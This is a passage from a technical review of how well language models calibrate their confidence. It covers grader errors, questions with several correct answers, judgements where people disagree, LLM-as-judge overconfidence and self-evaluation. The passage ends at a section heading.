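Sem-ECE, the framework of Wang, Xiao and colleagues, has two variants. One uses the same samples to select an answer and to estimate its probability. The other, their held-out method, uses half the samples to select the answer and the other half to estimate its probability. For the model above, the held-out share averages exactly 50%, because the second half gives an unbiased estimate of the probability of whichever answer was selected.

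The held-out share can still underestimate the probability of the model's most likely answer, because the answer selected from the first half of the samples is sometimes a different one. If the model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45% of the time, the less likely answer will lead in a set of 25 samples about 31% of the time, and the held-out share will average about 52% instead of 55%. Both errors shrink as the number of samples grows, and both are negligible when one answer is much more likely than the others.

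For an overconfident model, the held-out method gives a lower ECE on close questions than the ordinary method does. Wang, Xiao and colleagues show that when the top two answers are almost tied, the lower figure is also closer to the ECE that unlimited samples would give. When the gap is somewhat larger, the held-out method overcorrects, and the ordinary method comes closer.

In their tests of the five commercial models, the held-out ECE was lower for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but only by 0.006 to 0.020, and it still ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. Most of the miscalibration therefore comes from the models, not from this flaw in the measurement. Nakkiran and colleagues chose and scored answers on the same 50 samples, so their confidences are slightly too high when the leading answers are nearly tied, but an error this small could not make badly miscalibrated base models look well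 calibrated.

### Several correct answers

Suppose a model is asked for a prime number below 10 and answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often. Every answer is correct, but each makes up a quarter of the samples, so the model's confidence, measured by agreement among samples, is 25%. Taking more samples will not bring this figure closer to the model's 100% accuracy, because the model gives each answer with probability 25%.

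The loss on training text does not penalise this. If the text continues with each of the four primes equally often, a base model minimises its loss by giving each a probability of 25%. It is then calibrated about which prime the text contains, but underconfident about whether its answer is a prime. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues covers the first kind of calibration.

Wang, Ni and colleagues built a benchmark, MACE, to measure the problem. Its 12,000 questions cover six domains, including awards, political offices and rivers, and are split equally among questions with one, two, four and six correct answers. Many follow templates such as "Name one person who received this award between these years", so widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the kind of knowledge needed. People checked the answer lists, because a correct answer missing from a list would be marked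 wrong.

As the number of correct answers to a question rose from one to six, confidence measured by agreement among a model's answers fell more in larger models. It fell by 15 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 6 in the 8B model. The larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates between them, whereas the smaller one tends to repeat the few it can produce. This measure can therefore assign lower confidence to a model because it can produce more correct answers.

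Methods that ask about one answer at a time were less affected. For the 70B model, P(True) fell from 79% to 75%. But P(True) was worse than agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.75 when questions with all four numbers of correct answers were pooled.

As a remedy, Wang, Ni and colleagues add up the output probabilities of the sampled answers instead of using only the largest group. If the four primes each have a probability of 25% and each counts once, the total is 100%. The method raised the AUROC to 0.77 on the mixed questions and did about as well as the best existing methods on questions with one correct answer.

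The gain over agreement is small, and AUROC measures only ranking, so the improvement doesn't show that the totals are calibrated. The sum also doesn't distinguish several right answers from several wrong ones, so a model that alternated between the wrong answers 1, 4, 6 and 9 would get the same 100%. The method works to the extent that a model spreads its probability over many more strings when it doesn't know the answer, so that the samples capture less of the total probability.

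### Errors by graders

Calibration on open questions also depends on who or what marks the answers. The simplest automatic grader, exact match, accepts an answer only if its wording matches a reference answer, apart from details such as capital letters. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared exact match with human judgement on 141 answers to factual questions. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

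A grader that rejects many correct answers makes a model look overconfident. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, and 80 are correct. If the grader rejects 42% of the correct ones, measured accuracy falls to 46% and the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.34.

Strict grading can also lead a developer to choose the wrong way of computing confidence. Feng and colleagues fitted formulas that rescale a model's stated confidence and chose among them by Brier score, using exact match to grade the answers. On the 141 answers, the chosen formulas beat the original stated confidence by 0.239 under exact match but were worse by 0.103 under human grading. In a system that shows only answers with at least 80% confidence, they would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than the original confidence, and only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions,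 the chosen formula was again worse under human grading, but only by 0.017, which could be chance.

One answer from the study shows how the reversal happens. The model answered correctly with a stated confidence of 1.00, which rescaling lowered to 0.72. Exact match marked the answer wrong, so the squared error was 1.00 for the stated confidence and 0.52 for the rescaled one. When the answer is marked correct, the errors are 0 and 0.08.

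Let $p_{ai}$ and $p_{bi}$ be the confidences that two rules give to answer $i$, $s_i$ the grader's mark, $Y_i$ the true one and $w_i$ the answer's weight in the average. If $\Delta_s$ is rule $a$'s Brier score minus rule $b$'s under the grader's marks, and $\Delta_Y$ the same difference under the true marks, then

$$\Delta_s - \Delta_Y = -2\sum_i w_i\,(p_{ai} - p_{bi})(s_i - Y_i)$$

Grading errors matter only where the two rules disagree, and each wrongly rejected answer favours the rule that gave it less confidence. Exact match errs in one direction, so its errors add up instead of cancelling out.

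A looser matching rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, cut the number of correct answers rejected from 48 to 19, but it also accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers. Language models used as graders can recognise paraphrases, but they tend to reject correct answers that are missing from the reference list. On 26 such answers, graders that saw only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while graders that also saw retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

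Feng and colleagues' grader, FactForm, accepts answers that match a reference and checks the others against evidence from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so the answer cannot influence what it finds. On new answers, FactForm took an average of 0.08 points off correct ones, while language-model graders given only the references took off 0.16 to 0.20. FactForm gave wrong answers 0.07 points on average, compared with 0.03 from the strictest of those graders.

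Grading errors can also enter a model through training. Kapoor and colleagues found that training on about a thousand graded answers was enough to produce better confidence estimates than prompting alone. They used a strong language model as the grader and checked its grades against human grades. If a grader systematically rejected unusual wordings, models trained on its grades would learn to give such wordings low confidence.

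### Long answers made of many claims

Long answers need a separate confidence for each smaller part, because a biography or an explanation can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. A single confidence for the whole answer is not very informative. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, nine will be right on average, but the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Agreement between samples doesn't work as a measure of confidence in whole answers of this kind, because two samples will rarely make exactly the same set of claims.

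In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to label the reliability of each step in their reasoning. To create the training data, an automatic checker split each step into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and computed the share of claims that the evidence supported. Steps with a high share received a label such as "reliable", and the others "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften content from unreliable steps. The models learned to produce both the labels and the more cautious answers, and the smaller models were then trained further using a stronger one.

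Luo and colleagues scored answers on five benchmarks by combining the share of claims that were supported with the number supported, up to a target. Counting claims prevents a model from scoring well by writing very little. Qwen3-14B's average rose from 67.5 to 73.1 out of 100, with the largest gain on biographies, from 43.5 to 54.7. Training Qwen3-8B to refuse questions it was likely to get wrong lowered its average from 65.6 to 30.2, because a refusal also withholds the claims that would have been right. With reliability labels and the further training, Qwen3-8B reached 70.6.

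Better final answers suggest that the labels carry useful information, but the scores do not measure calibration. Measuring calibration would require checking, for example, whether 90% of the claims in steps labelled 90% reliable are supported. The result would still depend on the checker, which may count a true claim as unsupported if its search finds no evidence.

### The same questions with and without options

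Most multiple-choice and open benchmarks contain different questions, so a difference in calibration between them may come from the questions rather than the format. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked the same 4,326 SimpleQA questions in both formats. In one version the models had to produce the answer, and in the other they saw the correct answer among three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, stated their confidence in both versions.

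| Model | Accuracy without options | Accuracy with options | ECE without options | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |

Every model was much better calibrated when given answer options, mainly because the options made the questions easier. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy and ECE gives a rough estimate of mean confidence. For Llama 3 8B, the estimate is 86% without options and 80% with them. For GPT-4 Turbo, it is 82% in both formats. The models' confidence hardly changed, while their accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points, which narrowed the gap between the two.

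The number of options also affects calibration. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) varied it up to 60 on the same factual questions. In models with under a billion parameters, more options reduced the calibration error, because confidence fell faster than accuracy. In Qwen3.5-4B, adding options to a small set increased the error, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. Beyond 15 to 20 options, the error levelled off. A result for four options therefore may not hold for ten, let alone for a question without options.

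Giving the model answer options also makes measurements more stable. Kim and Kang asked questions from MMLU and SciQ, a set of science questions, in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They compared the calibration of stated confidence with that of the probability of the answer's tokens, and varied the prompt used to compute the probability. Changing the prompt often changed which of the two looked better in free text, but with options it never changed which had the higher AUROC. This may be partly because both multiple-choice prompts required a letter, whereas the free-text prompts differed more in what they required.

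The best way to ask a model about its confidence may also depend on the question format. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models either how uncertain they were about the question as a whole or how confident they were in their specific answer. On open questions, uncertainty about the question had a lower ECE, averaged over the benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, confidence in the answer had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC. The researchers suggest that a model can judge a particular answer more precisely when it has options to rule out. On open questions, they suggest, uncertainty about the question better reflects the large number of possible answers.

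The two formats used different questions, though. The open questions were trivia, questions that require combining several facts, and mathematics problems. The multiple-choice questions required a comparison of two things or a yes-or-no answer, and none were mathematical. The difference could therefore come from the subject or difficulty of the questions.

Individual results are also less clear than the averages. On a set of altered mathematics problems, GPT-4o's ECE was nearly the same for uncertainty (0.521) and confidence (0.526). On the yes-or-no questions, uncertainty did better, with an ECE of 0.079 against 0.103 for confidence, contrary to the general pattern. Asking the same questions in both formats, as Chhikara did, would show whether the pattern depends on the options.

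In another approach, from *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), a model lists several candidate answers to an open question and rates its confidence in each separately. If it gives 90% to its own answer and 80% to each of two incompatible alternatives, the three ratings cannot all be right, and dividing each by their sum would reduce the first to 36%. Writing plausible wrong answers requires only an understanding of the question, so a smaller model might be able to supply them. But high ratings conflict only if the answers exclude one another. For the prime number question, a model could rightly give close to 100% to each of 2, 3, 5 and 7, and dividing by the sum would bring its confidence in each back down to about 25%.

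## Calibration of judgements that have no single correct answer

Judgement questions, such as which of two texts is better written, have no correct answer to calibrate against, so researchers use people's answers instead. They can do this in at least four ways, and a confidence that is far too high by one standard can be too low by another.

### Four standards

Suppose 100 raters compare text A with text B, and 60 prefer A. A researcher can treat the majority's choice, A, as the right answer. The researcher can instead draw one rater at random and count A as right if that person prefers it, which happens 60% of the time. The researcher can also compare the model's forecast with the whole distribution of answers, 60% for A and 40% for B, or with the answer of one named rater.

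A model might be given many pairs of texts where 60% of raters prefer one text, A, and 40% prefer the other, and it might always pick A.

| Standard | What counts as right | 60% confidence in A | 95% confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A in every case | 40 points too low | 5 points too low |
| Randomly drawn person | A in 60% of cases | Calibrated | 35 points too high |
| Whole distribution | A forecast of 60% A, 40% B | Exact | Off by 35 points |
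| One named person | That person's choice | Depends on the person | Depends on the person |

The Brier score also favors the more confident model when answers are scored against the majority label, and the less confident model when they are scored against a random rater. Lower Brier scores are better, and 95% confidence scores 0.0025 against the majority label while 60% scores 0.16. Against a random rater, the scores are 0.3625 and 0.24.

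Matching the whole distribution of raters' answers is harder than being calibrated for a random rater. Suppose that 80% of raters agree with the model's choice on half the pairs, and 40% on the other half. A model with 60% confidence on every pair agrees with a random rater 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence is 20 percentage points away from the share of raters who agree on every pair.

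For a named person, 60% is the best forecast only if the model has no information about her. If she chose the shorter text nine times out of ten in the past, and A is shorter, 90% is a better forecast.

The majority label often comes from a handful of raters, which makes it harder to distinguish predicting the population's majority view from predicting a random person's answer. If 60% of a large population prefers A, a majority of five randomly drawn raters prefers A only about 68% of the time. With a single rater, the "majority" label is a random person's answer.

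Some tests hold models to more than one standard. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a model's scores to correlate with the human consensus at 0.80 or more. It then uses Cohen's kappa to compare the model with a typical annotator. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Human annotators had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another, and a model counts as human-like if its own average is within one standard deviation of that.

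### The objection that calibration is undefined

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that measures such as ECE assume every prediction is either right or wrong, and so do not apply where people inherently disagree. They demonstrate the problem on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. For each pair, 100 people marked whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

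Their test case is an imaginary forecaster that knows exactly what share of the 100 people chose each label. Measured against the majority label, the forecaster had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they had trained on the task, did better, with 0.14. The forecaster's top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its mean confidence is only the mean share of people who chose that label, about 75%. It could lower its ECE only by misstating how divided people are.

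The usual reply is that calibration is well defined once a researcher names a standard. Baan and colleagues supply one themselves when they propose comparing the forecast with the human distribution on each item. If $f_c(x)$ is the probability the model gives to label $c$ on item $x$, and $\pi_c(x)$ the share of people who chose it, the error is the total variation distance

$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\bigl|f_c(x) - \pi_c(x)\bigr|$$

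Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep ECE but change what counts as a correct answer. They draw the label at random from the annotators' answers, repeat this 100 times and average the results. The perfect forecaster is calibrated by this measure, apart from sampling noise, because a label that 60% of people chose is drawn about 60% of the time.

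The reply rebuts the claim that calibration has no meaning here, but it does not resolve the whole objection. Even after naming a standard, we have to choose whose answers to collect, and another pool of raters might split differently. On a moral dilemma, a model calibrated to a random person's answer describes what people think, and the majority may be mistaken. Some disagreement also comes from carelessness. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, points out that one rating per person is not enough to separate real differences between people from the noise in each person's own ratings.

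### Correcting confidence toward the wrong standard

The choice of standard matters in practice because developers often adjust a model's confidence after training. Tao and colleagues ran a small simulation with three groups of points, in which annotators always agreed on two groups and split 70 to 30 on the group between them. They trained a small network on majority labels, then adjusted its confidence with a temperature also fitted to majority labels. The adjustment lowered ECE against the majority label from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised ECE against a randomly drawn annotator from 6.26% to 9.64%.

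This happens because every point in the divided group carries the same majority label. The loss on those points keeps falling as confidence in that label approaches 100%, even though only 70% of annotators would agree with it. More flexible corrections fitted to the same labels failed in the same way.

Fitting the correction to the full distribution of annotators' labels avoids this. On ChaosNLI and three image datasets, two of which used simulated annotators, Tao and colleagues' best method of this kind had a random-annotator ECE 55% to 87% lower than ordinary temperature scaling. For fitting a temperature, one randomly chosen annotation per item worked as well as the full distribution, because the average loss over random annotators equals the loss against their distribution. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by fitting to individual annotations instead of a majority vote.

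*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), on rating the severity of cyberbullying, also reports that a correction with 12 parameters, fitted to annotators' label distributions, recovers most of the distribution. But ECE can overstate how much a correction helps. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, ECE against the majority label fell from 0.14 to 0.03, while the mean distance from the human distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of both very bad and nearly perfect forecasts.

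### Overconfident judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to grade other models' answers or choose the better of two. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 such judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers. They measured confidence from stated percentages, agreement among ten samples, and output probabilities.

When confidence was measured by the percentages judges stated, the best-calibrated judge, Qwen3-235B, had an ECE of 0.12 and chose correctly on 77% of pairs. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.39 and an accuracy of 50%, and its ECE was higher with the other two measures of confidence, at 0.47 and 0.45. Mistral-Nemo was the worst, with an ECE of 0.74 and an accuracy of 20%. Random guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so the scoring probably also counted ties or inconsistent choices as errors, which would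 make judges look more overconfident.

This is strong evidence that models from 2025 and earlier are overconfident, but on a different kind of question. Each JudgeBench pair contains one objectively correct answer and one subtly wrong one, so a judge is answering a listed-answer question with two options. An ECE of 0.39 on such pairs does not measure how well GPT-4o would forecast the split of a panel that divides 60 to 40 on style.

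### Confidence and the spread of human answers

A more direct test is whether models are less confident where people disagree more. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) had 19 language models label texts for properties such as stance, humour and politeness, and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each text had a single reference label. Against these labels, Claude Opus 5 had a median ECE of 0.066 over 15 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had slightly higher values. The other 16 models ranged from 0.17 to 0.33.

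For the politeness task, Ibrahim and Zaki compared the confidence of six models with the standard deviation of the five annotators' scores, which were given on a scale from 1 to 25. The strongest correlation was 0.14, for Opus 5, which was if anything slightly more confident where people disagreed more. Five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread, which weakens any correlation but would not turn a clear negative relationship into a positive one. Confidence that was well calibrated against one reference label therefore carried almost no information about human disagreement.

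On another task, judging how much empathy a reply shows, all 19 models did worse than random guessing on a score that weights the labels equally. The best model scored 31 out of 100 and guessing scored 33, while an older, much smaller model trained on the task's own labels had scored 72. The labels evidently follow conventions that a model can learn from examples but does not infer from the instructions.

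Lail asked GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial model, to predict the distribution of labels that 100 annotators had given each of 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs. Two random halves of the annotators differed from each other by 0.158 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2, which is about the smallest error a forecast could be expected to achieve. The model's error was three times as large, while its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. Neither its confidence nor the spread of its forecast indicated where the errors were. The model's error is roughly 0.24 when halved to convert it to total variation distance. This is about the same as RoBERTa's error in the 2022 study, although the two studies used different selections of items.

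Part of the difficulty is that a forecast of 60% can mean two things. A judge may know that raters are split 60 to 40, or it may believe that raters all agree but be unsure which way. Lail separates the two with an identity for entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I$$

Here $m$ is the judge's forecast of the next rater's answer, $p$ is the unknown distribution of raters' answers, and $I$ measures how much one more rater's answer would reveal about $p$. For a forecast of 60 to 40, the total uncertainty is 0.97 bits. If the judge knows that raters split 60 to 40, all of this uncertainty comes from their disagreement and $I$ is zero. If the judge is sure that raters agree but doesn't know which answer they share, all of it comes from the judge's ignorance, and asking a single rater would remove it.

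To estimate the two parts, Lail treats a model's forecast as equivalent to some number of human labels and adds these to the labels already collected. On ChaosNLI, a forecast was worth about five labels. If the model predicts 90% for A and ten raters split evenly, the combined estimate is (4.5 + 5) / 15, or 63%. Sending human annotators the 10% of items with the most estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than sending them the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. But the much simpler rule of sending the items with the fewest labels did about as well.

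Stated confidence did not distinguish ignorance from disagreement in a second experiment either. The same model forecast the rolls of 500 three-sided dice with known biases. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about a die. Confidence fell to 0.4 when the only information was that the die was weighted, although the forecasts were almost equally far from the truth. Perhaps the model treated an undescribed die as fair.

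### Samples are not a panel of raters

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested whether agreement among a model's own samples predicts agreement among people. They used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled with emotions by three to five people. They drew 40 answers per comment from each of four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and used entropy to measure the spread of the human and model labels.

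The correlation between the models' spread and people's spread was only 0.20 to 0.24. A version of RoBERTa trained on the dataset reached 0.47. Correcting the models' distributions afterwards brought them at most 14% closer to the human ones. The models agreed with people far more on "gratitude", which usually comes with explicit words of thanks, than on "approval", which a reader often has to infer from context.

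Inoshita and colleagues stress that people's labels differ because of their backgrounds and how they read a text, whereas a model's samples vary because of its output probabilities and the temperature setting. A model could be certain that people disagree about a comment, and certain which label is most common, yet give that label in all 40 samples.

Asking a model directly for the proportions of human labels captured disagreement among annotators better than sampling its answers repeatedly, but was usually worse for predicting the majority label. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. On texts that had divided annotators, stated proportions were closer to the human distribution in 98% of comparisons. For predicting the majority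 label, they did better in only 28%.

Ni and colleagues took models built on the same base and compared those trained by reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers to those trained on human preferences. On texts where people disagreed, the models trained on verifiable answers matched the distribution of human judgements better than the preference-trained models in only 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen texts, where people mostly agreed, they did so in 62%. Step-by-step reasoning helped the preference-trained models on both sets. The poor match on texts where people disagreed therefore seems to come from training that rewards a single right answer rather than from reasoning itself, though all these models date from 2025 or earlier.

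### Inflated scores

ECE does not apply to a score such as "2 out of 3" because the score is not a probability, but researchers can still check whether a model's 2 corresponds to a person's 2. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with human assessors on two datasets of search results. The models rated each passage's relevance to a query, in one version of the task as "relevant" or "not relevant" and in another on a scale from 0 to 3.

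| Measure, range over four models and two datasets | Two labels | Scale from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Passages rated above the human label | 19% to 45% | 45% to 67% |
| Passages rated below it | 2% to 11% | 5% to 12% |
| Cohen's kappa with the human label | 0.16 to 0.42 | 0.09 to 0.24 |

On the graded scale, the models' ratings were 0.5 to 0.9 points too high on average. Most errors were small. Models seldom gave an irrelevant passage the top score but often called it somewhat relevant. When Yu and colleagues converted the graded ratings to two labels, there was less overrating than when the models had only two labels to choose from.

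Four labels leave more room for disagreement than two, and kappa counts a 1 in place of a 0 as a complete miss unless it is weighted by distance. The lower kappa on the graded scale therefore does not show that the models understood less there. The upward bias is a more reliable result, since random disagreement would push ratings down as well as up. It still depends on the assessors, because the same models' ratings would look less inflated against those of a more generous panel.

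The models' confidence, read from the output probabilities, did not help to find the errors. On one dataset, for example, Gemma 3 4B had a mean confidence of 0.987 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.989 when it wrongly did so. When the models chose between two passages, swapping the order changed which passage they preferred in 24% to 45% of cases. In about three quarters of these reversals, confidence was above 0.95 in both orders. This failure does not depend on any human standard, because the models contradicted themselves.

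### When the best judge changes

Rankings of judges can depend on whose scores serve as the reference. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters as judges. In the first part, the judges saw a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. Phi-4 was the most accurate, at 89.6%. In the second part, the judges scored open-ended text from 1 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, Phi-4 ranked ninth, with a rank correlation of 0.21 with the reference scores. Phi-4-Reasoning, a related model trained to reason at length, ranked first, with 0.57.

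Laddha and colleagues conclude that judging correctness and judging quality draw on different capabilities. But the reference scores on MT-Bench came from two much larger language models, not from people. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries with human scores, Phi-4 came first again, with a correlation of 0.52, slightly ahead of the reasoning models.

Across all 16 judges, accuracy on right-or-wrong questions correlated more strongly with agreement with people on SummEval (0.84) than with agreement with the large models on MT-Bench (0.61). Phi-4's fall might mean that it is poor at scoring conversations, or only that it scores them differently from two large models. The study cannot separate these explanations without human scores for the MT-Bench conversations, because the two benchmarks differ both in material and in who gave the reference scores. The study also measured agreement between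 scores, not confidence, so it does not show how well calibrated the judges were.

### Predicting one person's ratings

The named-person standard matters when a product has to suit its user. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could reproduce ratings given by 321 Japanese high-school students. The students had answered biology questions, received feedback written by a language model, and rated it from 1 to 3 on six criteria.

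The researchers averaged students' ratings for each of the 36 combinations of feedback type and criterion. Without any information about the students, GPT-5's averages had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the real ones. For individual students, many models had correlations of only about 0.1 without examples. Averaging cancels out the differences between students, which a forecast for one student has to capture. Students may also rate inconsistently, which would limit how well any model could do.

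Showing a model six earlier ratings by the same student raised the individual correlation in every case. The highest was 0.48, for Gemini 3.5 Flash with the student's personality questionnaire included. But for the group averages, the examples often did not improve the larger models' rank correlation and sometimes lowered it.

Furuhashi and colleagues also measured the mean absolute error, which shows how far the models' scores are from the real ones, regardless of their order. In the first group experiment, adding students' personality traits to the prompt reduced this error for all six models but improved the rank correlation for only three. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.38, but the correlation also fell, from 0.53 to 0.10. A model can therefore match how generous a group's ratings are without predicting which feedback the group prefers.

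### Intervals for numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, a model can give a range instead of a single value. Its 90% intervals are calibrated if 90% of them contain the target value. The share that do is called coverage. Wide intervals make high coverage easy to achieve, since an interval from 1 to 10 contains every rating on a ten-point scale, so researchers also look at how wide the intervals are.

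Models tend to make their intervals too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models for rough estimates of quantities that have a true value. The models' 99% intervals contained the true value only 65% of the time on average. The researchers suggest that models behave as if the unlikely ends of their own distribution did not exist.

Conformal prediction corrects such intervals with data. In a simple version, a researcher takes items that already have human ratings, measures how far a model's rating is from the human one on each, and finds the distance that 90% of these errors do not exceed. If that distance is 2 points, a new rating of 7 gets the interval from 5 to 9. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) explains that such intervals are guaranteed to reach the chosen coverage if the new items are exchangeable with the earlier ones, which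 roughly means that they come from the same source. The guarantee also applies only to the average over items, so coverage can be lower on the most divisive ones.

Epstein and colleagues restored 99% coverage with a conformal adjustment. The adjustment also reduced a score that adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the true value by 54%. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied nine conformal methods to three models that rated summaries and reasoning. Coverage of the human scores rose toward the intended 90% as more items were used for fitting. Widening the intervals to the nearest whole rating also raised coverage, because an interval that ends at 3.9 just misses a human score of 4.

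Like percentages, these intervals need a standard. Suppose 100 people rate an essay from 1 to 10, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. A 90% interval for the mean rating in the wider population runs from about 5.7 to 6.3, but an interval that contains a randomly drawn person's rating 90% of the time has to run from about 3 to 9.

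## How well models evaluate their own answers

If a model could identify which of its answers were wrong, it could withhold them or try again without an outside grader. The usual argument that models can do this assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one, that a model can use this advantage on its own work, and that its verdict is not biased toward what it has already written. The argument needs all three assumptions, since a model could, for example, judge answers from other sources very accurately and still endorse nearly everything it writes.

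### Checking compared with answering

For some open-ended questions, checking an answer is easier than finding one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 can take 24 trial divisions, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Answers to trivia questions usually can't be checked by calculation. Someone who doesn't know who the third US president was may recognise the name when they see it, but they can't work out whether "James Monroe" is right.

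When a question lists its options, checking an answer is nearly the same task as choosing it, because a model that picks B has already compared B with the other options. A judgement question has no correct answer to check against.

When a question has only one right answer, checking an answer is in one sense never harder than answering, because a judge can work out its own answer and compare the two. This doesn't help a model judge its own work, since it would be comparing its answer with the same answer. Self-evaluation is only useful if the model has some other way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

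In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether base models could evaluate their own answers. The models answered trivia questions, arithmetic and word problems, and programming tasks, then gave the probability that each answer was true, called P(True). The largest model's answers were right far more often when it gave them a P(True) above 50% than they were overall, and this gap grew with model size. They suggest that checking improves faster than answering as models grow, which fits the intuition that checking is often easier.

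The result shows that the verdicts carry information, but a model could produce the same pattern without checking its answers. Suppose it is 90% sure of half its answers and 30% sure of the rest, and is right at those rates. If it repeats these figures when asked for a verdict, the answers it rates above 50% will be right 90% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had eleven models answer questions and then judge answers to the same questions from three other, mostly weaker, models. Models that answered better were also better judges on average, but the link was weak for individual questions. After controlling for whether the judged answer was right, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging an answer to it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset and never reached 0.5.

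Some judges got nearly everything right on easy mathematics problems, which left little variation to correlate. This can't explain the correlations of between 0.13 and 0.29 that all eleven judges had on the harder questions of MMLU-Pro.

The judges accepted too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. On writing tasks, where human preferences served as the reference, the excess was 23 to 36 points. Even strong judges often accepted wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves. Other models had written the answers, so a preference for their own writing can't explain this.

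Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, which raised the correlations by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved the verdicts of judges that answered more than half the questions correctly. Weaker judges too often compared a right answer with their own wrong one.

### A model's own mistakes

Models are especially bad at judging their own wrong answers, because they tend to produce answers that they also rate as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that, without solved examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models, whose mistakes may be more obvious.

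Showing a model several of its own answers made it a better judge of any one of them. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and listed them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas. In their example, which asks for the third US president, the list contains James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington, and the model has to say whether "James Monroe" is true. The list supplies alternatives and shows that the model gives Jefferson more often than Monroe. Self-evaluation improved on all the short-answer tasks, but less on programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems. Perhaps the improvement was smaller there because five long answers rarely repeat one another, so a list of them gives less evidence of agreement.

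Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86 for separating questions it usually got right from the others.

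This ability only partly transferred to new tasks. A model trained on trivia alone had an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on Python programming and 0.62 on grade-school word problems. P(IK) was often badly calibrated on these tasks, and usually too low. Adding three more tasks to the training data raised the AUROC on the word problems, which were still new to the model, to 0.75, but P(IK) was then too high.

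A model might do well on this test by learning which questions are hard in general. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with similar abilities but different training data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's, so P(IK) contains some information about the particular model.

### Endorsing right answers and rejecting wrong ones

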